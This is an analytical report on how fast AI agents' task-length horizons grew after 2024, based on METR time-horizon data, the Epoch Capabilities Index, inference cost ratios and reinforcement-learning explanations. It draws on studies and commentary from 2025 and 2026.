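Rounding GPT-2 to 2 seconds changes the 7.6 to 7.3. Starting from Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4 raises the growth rate on TH1.1 from 5.6x to 16x a year, because it leaves out the flat year after GPT-4. On TH1, Claude 3 Opus (6.4 minutes) was behind GPT-4's November version (8.5 minutes), so growth measured from Claude 3 Opus includes catching up as well as progress at the frontier.

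TH1 shows hardly any speed-up from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which helps explain why careful observers in 2025 saw only a modest change. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically (3.3x a year), 185 days in 2024 (3.9x) and 135 days in 2025 (6.5x). He described progress as perhaps 50% faster than before, and noted that large increases in RL had not produced very large jumps.

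Recovery from the slow year after GPT-4 can't fully explain the fast growth, because it would only have returned horizons to the old trend. If the horizon had doubled every 7.6 months from GPT-4 onward, it would have reached 67 minutes by the release of Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 320 minutes for that model on TH1.1, with an interval that starts at 170 minutes.

The same check on TH1 is inconclusive. Extending a line from GPT-4 at 6.9 months per doubling predicts 139 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is inside METR's interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. GPT-4 was above the trend of its time, so a line that starts from it is unusually hard for later models to exceed. The evidence that the faster growth was more than a recovery is therefore much stronger on the revised task set than on TH1, the original.

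Starting the fit in 2023 is a reasonable compromise, because it includes both the slow year and the fast growth after it. METR's January fit from that date gave a doubling time of 131 days. Poleg, using a later METR results file that covers 26 models, reports about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days for the whole series. A doubling time of 129 days means growth of 7x a year, roughly twice the slope of a 3x trend. The 131-day and 129-day figures are nearly identical, so there is no sign that the first models of 2026 slowed the trend.

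### Why 2 to 30 minutes may be easy to cross

Growth in horizons could also speed up because some stretches of task length are easier to cross than others. In October 2026, Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Their formula for an agent's chance of success p on a task of length t is:

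ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and α is the agent's ability. The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. METR's method makes f a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian let it be any spline (a smooth curve built from several pieces) that never decreases. Their model uses the same f and β for all agents, whereas METR fits each agent's curve separately.

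METR (2026) had already written in January that a spline of this general kind would be better, but it kept the simpler curve, partly so that outsiders could understand the method. METR later tried a separate spline for each agent. These didn't beat a straight line with a shared β, but the shared spline did. The statisticians held back about a fifth of the 79 task families at a time and predicted the results on them. On average, their two versions of the spline model did better than the straight line on all 12 scores. Much of the gain came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

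The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart. Leading models went through most of the flat range between mid-2024 and early 2025. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in nine months, a doubling every 2.6 months.

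Growth stayed fast after horizons passed 30 minutes, when it should have fallen back to the old rate if the flat range were the whole explanation. From o3 (121 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours), the horizon doubled every 3.8 months, which is 9x a year. Only the Opus 4.6 value includes METR's March correction, so the true rate is probably slightly faster. The horizon doubled every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, using values from the same January release, and TH1 gives almost the same result.

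Task length grew far more slowly below 2 minutes, doubling every 9.4 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5. Crossing the flat range can't explain the difference between 9.4 and about 3.7 months, because neither comparison includes that range. However, very short tasks are a different kind of test, so the size of the difference is approximate.

The o3 comparison also depends heavily on which model it ends with. If the value for Opus 4.6 were 5.3 hours, the lower end of its interval, the doubling time would be 7 months, the old rate. Lee notes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Ending with GPT-5.2 instead gives a doubling time of about five months. But o3 was unusually far above the trend, which makes growth from that point look slower than it was. The flat range could explain part of the highest growth estimates, such as 16x or 17x a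 year, but growth above that range was still much faster than 3x a year.

The statisticians also compared METR's published horizons with each agent's ability α, a measure that doesn't require converting difficulty back into human time. After rescaling, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's straight-line method uses an agent's results on tasks of every length, so the flat range distorts it less than one might expect. A bend in METR's published series is therefore largely a bend in estimated ability as well, although the values are less accurately described as time horizons between 2 and 30 minutes.

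Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart represent equal gains in ability. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and their model doesn't use release dates. Their concern also applies to future tasks, because nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising evenly with length beyond the longest tasks in TH1.1. If difficulty again barely rises over some range of lengths, horizons could shoot up without a matching gain in ability, and if it rises steeply, progress could appear to stall.

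### Errors in the human timings

All of these tests take the human times as given. The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler dropped that assumption and allowed for tasks with few timings, tasks that no human completed, and failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. Changes of that size would put annual growth between roughly 8x and 13x instead of at 10x, still well above 3x.

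The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, since people who give up or fail would usually have needed longer than those who succeed. Even if the oldest model had the smallest increase and the newest had the largest, this would add only a fifth of a doubling to the growth over the whole period. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower all horizons by a factor of 2.3, without changing the growth rate.

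ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers, which could bias the measured growth rate, and has asked METR for the data. Stronger programmers finish sooner, so the recorded times for the hardest tasks would be too short, and recent models' horizons would be too low. This bias would make a speed-up look smaller and could not produce a false one. If it had shortened the newest horizons by a third relative to those of two years before, measured growth of 10x a year would really have been about 12x.

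## Results on other benchmarks

The faster growth since 2024 could be general or limited to software. If RL on checkable tasks caused it, growth should have sped up about as clearly in mathematics as in software, and less in work that depends on judgment.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The broadest evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its analysis of data up to late 2025, Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the best scores over time, placing the join where the lines fit the data best. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, a 90% speed-up.

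Points per year on the ECI don't translate directly into a factor like 3x or 10x, because the scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. A model with 150 points isn't 20% more capable than one with 125. If Epoch AI doubled every score, the index would predict benchmark results just as well, but the yearly gains would be twice as large. The ratio between the two slopes would stay the same, so the 90% increase is the figure to compare with METR's data. If a horizon that doubles every seven months started doubling 90% faster, its annual growth would rise from 3.3x to just under 10x.

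The rule of thumb that Naam cites, five points per doubling of task length, gives similar growth rates of 3x a year before April 2024 and 8x after. But these rates depend heavily on the rule. If a doubling took four points, the same slopes would mean 4x and 13x, and if it took six, they would mean 2.5x and 5.7x.

The rule also comes from models that METR had tested, so some agreement with METR's growth rates is built in. Applying it to models beyond the range METR can measure is riskier still. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. TH1.1 has hardly any tasks that long, so it can't confirm the estimate.

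In May 2026 Marcus pointed out that Claude Mythos Preview was close to the ECI trend, although its 16-hour result on METR's chart had caused alarm. This is a reason to doubt that growth sped up again in early 2026. It isn't evidence against the 2024 speedup, because a trend line through recent ECI scores already includes that faster growth.

The ECI extends the finding beyond METR's tasks, but mostly to other work that a machine can score. Naam argues that machine-scored benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones in real jobs, even within computer science.

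### Time horizons in other fields

In 2025 METR applied its time-horizon method to nine benchmarks from different fields. The horizons differed more than 100-fold across the benchmarks. The median doubling time was about four months, equivalent to growth of about 8x a year, but doubling times varied widely.

In a January 2026 note, METR described horizons in mathematics as fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for visual computer use, where an agent works from what appears on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. The note also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. GPT-5, released a couple of months before Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a software horizon of two to four hours.

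If time horizons double every four months, a field with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter is 21 to 27 months behind, but its horizons aren't necessarily growing more slowly.

The median doubling time of four months shows that task length has also grown quickly outside METR's software tasks. It is weaker evidence that growth has sped up, because a single doubling time for each benchmark doesn't show whether the rate has changed. A benchmark that was far too hard for 2022 models can only show the later rate.

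The choice of tasks may make growth look faster than it is across all work. METR writes in its note that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Benchmarks therefore include little work that will stay out of reach for a decade. Because most benchmarks share this bias, agreement among nine of them is weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent measurements. But the bias could produce a false speed-up only if it had become stronger since 2024.

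METR's method gives no usable horizon for some work. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs, has a price for each job, which should be a decent guide to the hours it takes. But OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and the note's author did not know why. That corresponds to a β near zero in METR's formula, which makes the success curve almost level, so it crosses 50% far outside the data or not at all. Since these are software jobs, the problem also occurs close to METR's own field.

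### Tasks that need judgment

For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

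These results measure the models' level of ability, not how fast it is growing. A model can have a time horizon of many hours on software tasks and still fail to design an evaluation that specialists would use. The philosophy task may be more informative, because scoring an argument probably takes a person much less time than the software tasks that the same models complete. If so, the models find it hard for some reason other than its length.

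METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The staff found none of the designs useful, so a design can presumably meet the bar without being useful.

A growth rate can't be calculated from two verbal grades a year apart. The grades are ranked, but the distance between them isn't defined or tied to human working time. To show that the rate changed, METR would also need grades for models from before 2024, and those models might all have received the lowest grade.

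A count of zero useful designs is even less informative about growth, because a model can improve greatly and still produce none in a small test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers judge 30 designs from each of two models. The older model produces a useful design 0.1% of the time, so the researchers would find none in 97% of such tests. The newer model succeeds 5% of the time, fifty times as often, but they would still find none in 21% of tests.

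Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short. He welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations but said much more work is needed.

Some open-ended work has a score that a program can check. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 documented steps. METR used the contest to compare people and agents by cost, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours on each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

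Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. METR calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each model, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the better value. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. METR estimates that people with $10,000 would have sped it up by about 4%.

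The newer models did better, but growth from $0 can't be expressed as an annual multiple. METR also regards its human cost figure as very uncertain. If that figure partly reflects earlier, easier steps, it understates what people would cost for the agents' task, which started from code that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Even so, the modest gains suggest that automatic scoring alone doesn't make a task easy for agents. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but many were not very original.

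### The criticism that METR's tasks are too clean

Witkin bases much of his criticism on differences that METR itself listed between its tasks and real work. A program scores every METR task, and none involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks limit resources or penalize a single mistake, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it. Lee adds that real tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well.

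Kwa and colleagues defined 16 "messiness" factors based on such differences and scored every task of a minute or longer on them. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

The 30% figure is out of date as a measure of level, because the analysis includes no models released after early 2025. METR's reply concerns the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates had improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. This is good evidence against the claim that progress occurs only on tidy tasks. It is weaker evidence about the change in 2024, because the data end about a year later and a program can score even the messier tasks. A gap that opened as developers expanded RL during 2025 would not appear in the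 data.

Benchmark designers could address this criticism by using more realistic tasks or tasks that reproduce particular features of real work. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, discusses that choice. The messiness scores are part of the second approach, which lets researchers check whether a given feature affects the trend.

Marcus accepts that Mythos Preview is much better at coding than its predecessors. He objects that METR's chart covers only software and that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability. METR's January note supports his first objection, reporting differences of 40 to 100 times between fields. On reliability, the 80% series also grew faster after 2023, but Marcus is right that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

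METR's fitted curve can't reliably estimate time horizons at 95% or 99% success. Extending the February curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 95% horizon of about three minutes and a 99% horizon of under ten seconds, but these values are too sensitive to the assumed shape of the curve to mean much. A few faulty tasks would also be enough to keep any model below 99%. Measuring such horizons would require a large set of almost flawless tasks.

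Marcus also suspects that much of the recent progress comes from tools such as code interpreters and verification, and he expects these methods to work best in coding and mathematics. METR's agents could already run commands, so access to tools alone can't explain the faster growth on METR's chart. Newer models may use the same tools better, since training on checkable tasks would encourage this.

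Witkin's point about memorised answers could matter more for the growth rate than his point about messiness. Most of METR's longer tasks come from HCAST, and about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from HCAST. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks.

Memorisation exaggerates growth if newer models have memorised more solutions than older ones had. Suppose, as an extreme and invented case, that a new model passes a third of the tasks at every length from memory, while an older model passes none that way. The new model's measured success rate is then 50% at the length where it can solve only a quarter of the remaining tasks. With β between 0.6 and 1, its measured horizon is three to six times its true horizon.

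An error of that size would be serious, because two years of growth at 10x a year instead of 3.3x would make task lengths about nine times as long. But that size is an upper limit, and the actual error is probably smaller, because older models also trained on public text and may have memorised some of the same solutions. Comparing growth on tasks with and without public solutions would show how much of the speed-up, if any, comes from memorisation.

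Witkin says METR rewarded slow work by paying the people it timed $50 to $100 an hour, though they could also earn bonuses for finishing quickly. Like other errors in the human times, this would mainly affect the length of the horizons and have less effect on how fast they grow.

### Where the speed-up appears

The evidence for faster growth is strongest on benchmarks with a program to score them and results from both before and after 2024.

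| Kind of work | Level | Evidence of a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined (ECI) | Not measured in task length | Yes, about 90% |
| Mathematics | Horizons similar to software | Yes, on Epoch AI's mathematics index |
| Machine-learning code without outside tools (WeirdML V2) | Not measured in task length | None found, but the early record is short |
| Visual computer use | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than software | One growth rate can't show a change |
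| Designing evaluations | No design judged useful | Two grades, a year apart |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Below human performance | No growth rate |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Gains of 1.5% at most | Older models at zero |

Records of companies' own research tasks are also too short to compare recent growth with growth before 2024. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated success on tasks of two to four hours rises from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026.

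RL on checkable tasks would produce this pattern. A general speed-up would look the same, because researchers have long records mostly for checkable tasks. Models are weaker at judgment-heavy work, but their poor results there are not evidence that progress on it has failed to speed up.

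## Cost records and the inference-spending explanation

If higher inference spending explains the faster growth since 2024, growth should slow once agents cost about as much as the people who could do the same work.

### Ord's argument that longer outputs explain most of the gains

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord plotted the benchmark scores of two Anthropic models against the amount of text they produced. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at greater or lesser length, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from.

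The reasoning model's score rose steadily each time its output grew by a given multiple. Ord compared the two models at the older model's output length and attributed the gap to RL alone. He attributed the rest of the reasoning model's gain to longer outputs.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal output length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
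| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the newer model's longest outputs were about 30 times as long as the older model's, so each answer cost about 30 times as much. Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier divided the gains about equally between RL and longer reasoning. But even with reasoning switched off, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one, and Ord counted that extra text as inference spending.

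His percentages don't mean that money alone would have produced these gains, because the older model had not learned to make good use of 30 times as much text. RL taught the newer model to do so. The comparison also covers only one pair of models and uses exam questions rather than METR's software tasks.

Ord expects such gains to run out because inference costs recur with every answer. If a programmer charges $120 for a job, few customers will pay an agent $300 for it.

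A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* objects that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. That could justify higher spending where people are scarce or too slow, but otherwise the client can hire a person. If a job is worth $50,000 to a client and an engineer will do it for $2,000, the client has little reason to spend much more than that on an AI agent.

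### The cost-ratio test

Ryan Greenblatt, who in 2025 had judged progress to be perhaps 50% faster than before, disputes the step from rising bills to unsustainable spending. Longer jobs cost more when people do them too, he argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. An agent that works ten times as long on a task ten times as long is no worse value than before. His test is whether AI cost is rising as a fraction of human cost:

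cost ratio = C / (h × w)

Here C is the cost of running the agent on a task at its time horizon, h is the horizon in human hours, and w is the hourly wage. In the invented cases below, the horizon grows 10x a year and the wage is $120.

| | Horizon | Human cost | AI cost, flat case | Ratio | AI cost, climbing case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | $120 | $12 | 10% | $12 | 10% |
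| After 1 year | 10 hours | $1,200 | $120 | 10% | $600 | 50% |
| After 2 years | 100 hours | $12,000 | $1,200 | 10% | $30,000 | 250% |

The cost of a run rises steeply in both cases, so a rising bill doesn't show which one holds. In the flat case, the agent's cost stays at a tenth of the human price, so it doesn't prevent another year of growth. In the climbing case, the agent's cost passes the human price after about 17 months. From then on, few customers would give the agent the longest tasks it can do.

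Greenblatt expects each model's costs to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, after which extra money buys less and less. In his view, a better model mainly extends the range of task lengths over which costs stay proportional. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably took much more computing relative to human cost. His charts use made-up data to illustrate the distinction, so they are not evidence that the ratio stayed flat.

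Failures push the break-even cost ratio below 100%. At the 50% horizon, a customer pays for two runs per success on average, so the agent breaks even at a ratio of 50%, excluding the cost of checking which runs worked. *Agent economics* extends this to longer tasks with a rough model, which assumes that an agent's chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. Cost per success then rises exponentially with task length, while human cost rises only in proportion to it. A tenfold price cut would therefore extend the affordable length by only about 3.3 half-lives. This limit applies to a given agent, and a more reliable successor would have a longer half-life.

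### What agents cost on METR's tasks

For *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord asked METR for its cost data to find real values of the ratio. METR told him its total spending would be misleading. It wants the best result a model can achieve at any price, so it keeps agents running until performance levels off, and sometimes long after.

Ord instead used a chart, published by METR with its GPT-5 results, that shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending. He drew lines of constant hourly cost across it, counting hours by how long the work takes a human. A model is the best value where its curve touches the cheapest of these lines, and beyond that point each extra dollar buys less. The last column below shows his readings divided by the chart's human cost of $120 an hour.

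| Model and point on its curve | Cost per human hour | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best value | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 (from xAI), best value | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4, where its curve levels off | $13 | 11% |
| o3, best value | $40 | 33% |
| o3, tasks of 1.5 hours | $350 | 290% |
| GPT-5, tasks of 45 minutes | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5, tasks of 2 hours | $120 | 100% |

On the chart, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending is driving part of METR's trend. But he compared costs with horizons, not release dates, and noted that a proper test would use release dates and more models.

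Ord's own readings don't show hourly costs rising steadily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and Grok 4, released in 2025, had the same best hourly cost. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, the hourly cost near the full horizon fell by about two-thirds while the horizon grew. These are only two pairs of models, but both fit Greenblatt's account better than Ord's.

The OpenAI prices are also doubtful. METR estimated them from the price of o1, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. A later METR chart, which measures the amount of text produced instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the rest, but it still shows a link between longer horizons and more computing.

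GPT-5's curve is more informative about returns to spending, because an error that multiplies every price equally doesn't change the curve's shape. A 45-minute task cost about $10 and a two-hour task about $240. Spending rose about 25-fold while task length rose 2.7-fold, so each doubling of task length multiplied the cost by nearly ten. Greenblatt had suggested a similar multiple, eight, for easily checked work beyond the range where cost rises in proportion to task length.

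The data behind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also show diminishing returns to inference. In every release period covered, performance levelled off beyond some amount of output. Replacing a tenfold increase in training compute took about 25 times as much inference, and models with more training scored higher at any inference budget. A developer can therefore increase task length somewhat by spending more on inference, but still needs a better-trained model to reach the best results.

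### Prices fall for old capabilities and rise for new ones

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to Ord that a high price for a new capability doesn't last. Its example comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens (pieces of words) to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or about 5x a year.

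Smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs, shorter reasoning and cheaper chips all help reduce the cost of having AI do a given task. Epoch AI estimates that this cost falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year. At 10x a year, a job that costs $50,000 when an agent can first do it costs $500 two years later. The fall could slow if models can't shrink below some size without losing general ability. Benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small models trained on larger ones' outputs tend to do better on tests than in actual use.

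The falling price eventually makes a new capability affordable, but it doesn't fully answer Ord's concern about the growth rate. In the climbing case above, one year after agents cost as much as people, the best agent can do tasks ten times as long at five times the human price. If the price then falls 10x a year, it matches the human price eight months later, so affordable task length takes 20 months to grow tenfold, or 3.9x a year. If the price falls only 5x a year, the growth rate is 3.2x, close to the rate before 2024. In the flat case, affordable task length grows at the full 10x a year.

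The most detailed price record is in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from MIT's FutureTech group. The researchers multiplied the number of tokens models used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs by the lowest available prices, which they took from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks model prices. The data cover April 2024 to November 2025 and include 138 price observations for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix.

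For each benchmark, the researchers fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of success, and β₂ is the rate at which the price changes at a fixed score. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. At a fixed score, prices fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4x to 11.5x) and 11.7x on AIME (5.3x to 25.9x). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7x, but its interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall.

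Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3x to 18x a year, depending on the benchmark. A person would charge the same for a fixed set of questions each year, so the AI cost of a record score rose relative to the human cost. This supports Ord, but the record holder's price is a poor guide to the lowest price of nearly the same score. On AIME, for example, a model costing $0.10 matched a $1.00 model from about three months earlier.

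Other estimates of the price trend vary widely. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI's price was falling 13x a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token at constant quality fell only about 40% a year (1.7x) between January 2025 and July 2026. Its price index, which combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability score estimated from benchmarks, did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

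Much of the gap arises because the faster estimates track the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. A price per token also leaves out savings from using fewer tokens, which were the main reason costs fell in Epoch AI's FrontierMath example.

Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task either. But the token counts for that series come from one measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. The 13x estimate is based on Epoch AI data with 87 models on the cost frontier, and Zhu's series covers only 14 of them, so it can't refute that estimate. The fall of 5x to 10x a year is reasonable for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Buyers who stay with one model save far less, since the posted prices of existing models barely moved.

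### What extra money bought on the NanoGPT speedrun

In METR's NanoGPT test, the expenditure horizon is the budget at which the cost ratio reaches 100%. It ranged from $0 to $3,300 for the six models, well below their $10,000 limit.

The comparison depends on METR's (2026) estimate that people would spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in training speed. METR interviewed two leading contributors, who estimated that six of their records had taken about 140 hours and improved speed by 9.8% in total. An AI model also estimated the effort behind each record from the record's code. The cost per 1% stayed surprisingly steady while volunteers cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half.

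The assumed human cost of $2,500 per 1% speed-up is very uncertain, so METR recalculated the results at $1,000 and $10,000. At each break-even budget, the agent and a person achieve the same speed-up, so dividing the budget by the assumed human cost per 1% gives the agent's speed-up in percent.

| Assumed human cost per 1% | Claude Opus 4.8: budget | Speed-up | GPT-5.5: budget | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
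| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Both agents made most of their progress within the first few thousand dollars. After that, GPT-5.5 spent four times as much to gain another 0.02 percentage points. Opus 4.8 gained about 0.1 points from the rest of its budget (its last figure is above the $10,000 limit, so it presumably includes an assumption of no gain after the run ended). People would have gained more than 2.5 points for the same money, at METR's estimate of their cost.

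METR explains the pattern by comparing it to apple picking. An agent that can reach only the low branches soon strips them, leaving little for a second agent of the same kind. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small changes to a few settings.

In most runs, between 70% and 90% of the money went on computing for experiments, not on the agent's own output. METR thinks a more efficient setup would reach the same speed-ups for less money, but probably wouldn't raise the maximum speed-up. The starting code already included some improvements made by AI, which left later agents less to find. The Decoder points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance.

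The differences between generations support Greenblatt's view. All the models had the same budget limit, but GPT-5 made no real progress and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. A larger budget can't explain that difference, although the newer model may have used the money better. Within each model, however, extra spending soon stopped improving results.

### How much of the faster rate spending explains

GPT-5's cost curve gives a rough estimate of how much spending would have to rise to lift growth from 3.3x to 10x a year on its own. Developers would have to extend the horizon a further threefold each year. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the cost per task by nearly ten, so a threefold extension multiplies it by about 37. Human wages for the longer task would also triple, so the agent's cost relative to them would rise 12-fold. An agent that started at 1% of the human cost would reach 12% after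 one year and about 150% after two.

If agents were that cheap at the start, increased spending could therefore have produced the whole speed-up for about two years, but not for much longer. The cost of benchmark records has risen 3x to 18x a year, which is in the range this explanation requires. On METR's own tasks, however, the hourly cost fell from o3 to GPT-5, which is evidence against it.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate this more directly. They measured the yearly rise in the logit of benchmark scores, both overall and with cost held fixed. In METR's formula, the logit rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon if β is constant, so spending accounts for the same share of the rise in both. The last column uses that relation to convert growth of 10x a year into growth at fixed cost.

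| Benchmark | Price observations | Yearly rise in logit | Rise at fixed cost | Share linked to cost | Implied horizon growth at fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% | 3.3x |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% | 6.4x |
| AIME | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% | 7.0x |

Higher spending would account for the entire speed-up if it affected performance on METR's tasks as it did on GPQA Diamond, and for a third to two-fifths if it affected performance as it did on the other two benchmarks. The lower range is more plausible because fixing software bugs, which SWE-bench tests, is much closer to METR's tasks than answering science questions is. But the SWE-bench estimate rests on 13 observations and has a large margin of error. Among the seven record-setting results on GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed made no difference, though cost and date may rise too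 closely together in so small a sample to separate their effects.

Holding the cost of a whole benchmark fixed is also stricter than Greenblatt's test, because it allows no extra money for longer tasks. Some of the spending it removes may therefore be what longer tasks ordinarily cost. If rising costs had already contributed to growth before 2024, they explain less of the change in rate than these figures suggest.

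The AIME result and Ord's attribution of 92% of the gain on that benchmark to longer outputs can both be right, because Ord counted tokens and the MIT group counted dollars. Ord also compared two models from late 2024 and early 2025, whereas the MIT data include many later models that could reason at length cheaply. Longer reasoning can account for most of a gain without raising the cost much if the price per token falls fast enough.

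*METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at 10x a year but says inference spending may be raising the rate temporarily. Increasing spending from 11% to 100% of the human price lengthened GPT-5's horizon 2.7-fold, equivalent to about five months of progress at 10x a year. This gain is a one-off because repeating the increase would make the AI cost far more than a person.

The supply of computing also sets a limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running agents grows 4.6x in a year. If each hour's worth of human work needed 5x as much computing every year, as in the climbing case, the total amount of work agents could do would fall despite that growth.

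The part of the gain that comes from cheaper chips can continue, because they let developers buy more computing at the same cost ratio. The MIT group uses a 30% annual fall in hardware cost, so the same money buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year. On GPT-5's curve, that lengthens the horizon by only about 12% a year. If the share of growth linked to cost is the 15% to 19% found for mathematics and software, growth would slow from 10x to roughly 6x or 7x a year once spending per task stopped rising. The remaining growth would still be about twice the old rate and would need another cause.

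## Training experiments and the reinforcement-learning explanation

Reinforcement learning (RL) can make an agent better at a task without raising the cost of each attempt, so it could explain the growth that doesn't depend on rising spending per task. The timing also fits, because developers increased RL computing much faster than the rest of training in 2024 and 2025. Whether RL can keep growth at 10x a year depends on how much each increase in RL computing improves capability, and on how many more increases developers can afford.

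### How RL on checkable tasks works

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) describes a typical method. The model receives 48 maths problems and writes 16 solutions to each. A program checks every final answer and scores the solution, for example 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The training software then subtracts each problem's average score from the scores of its solutions. If four of the 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

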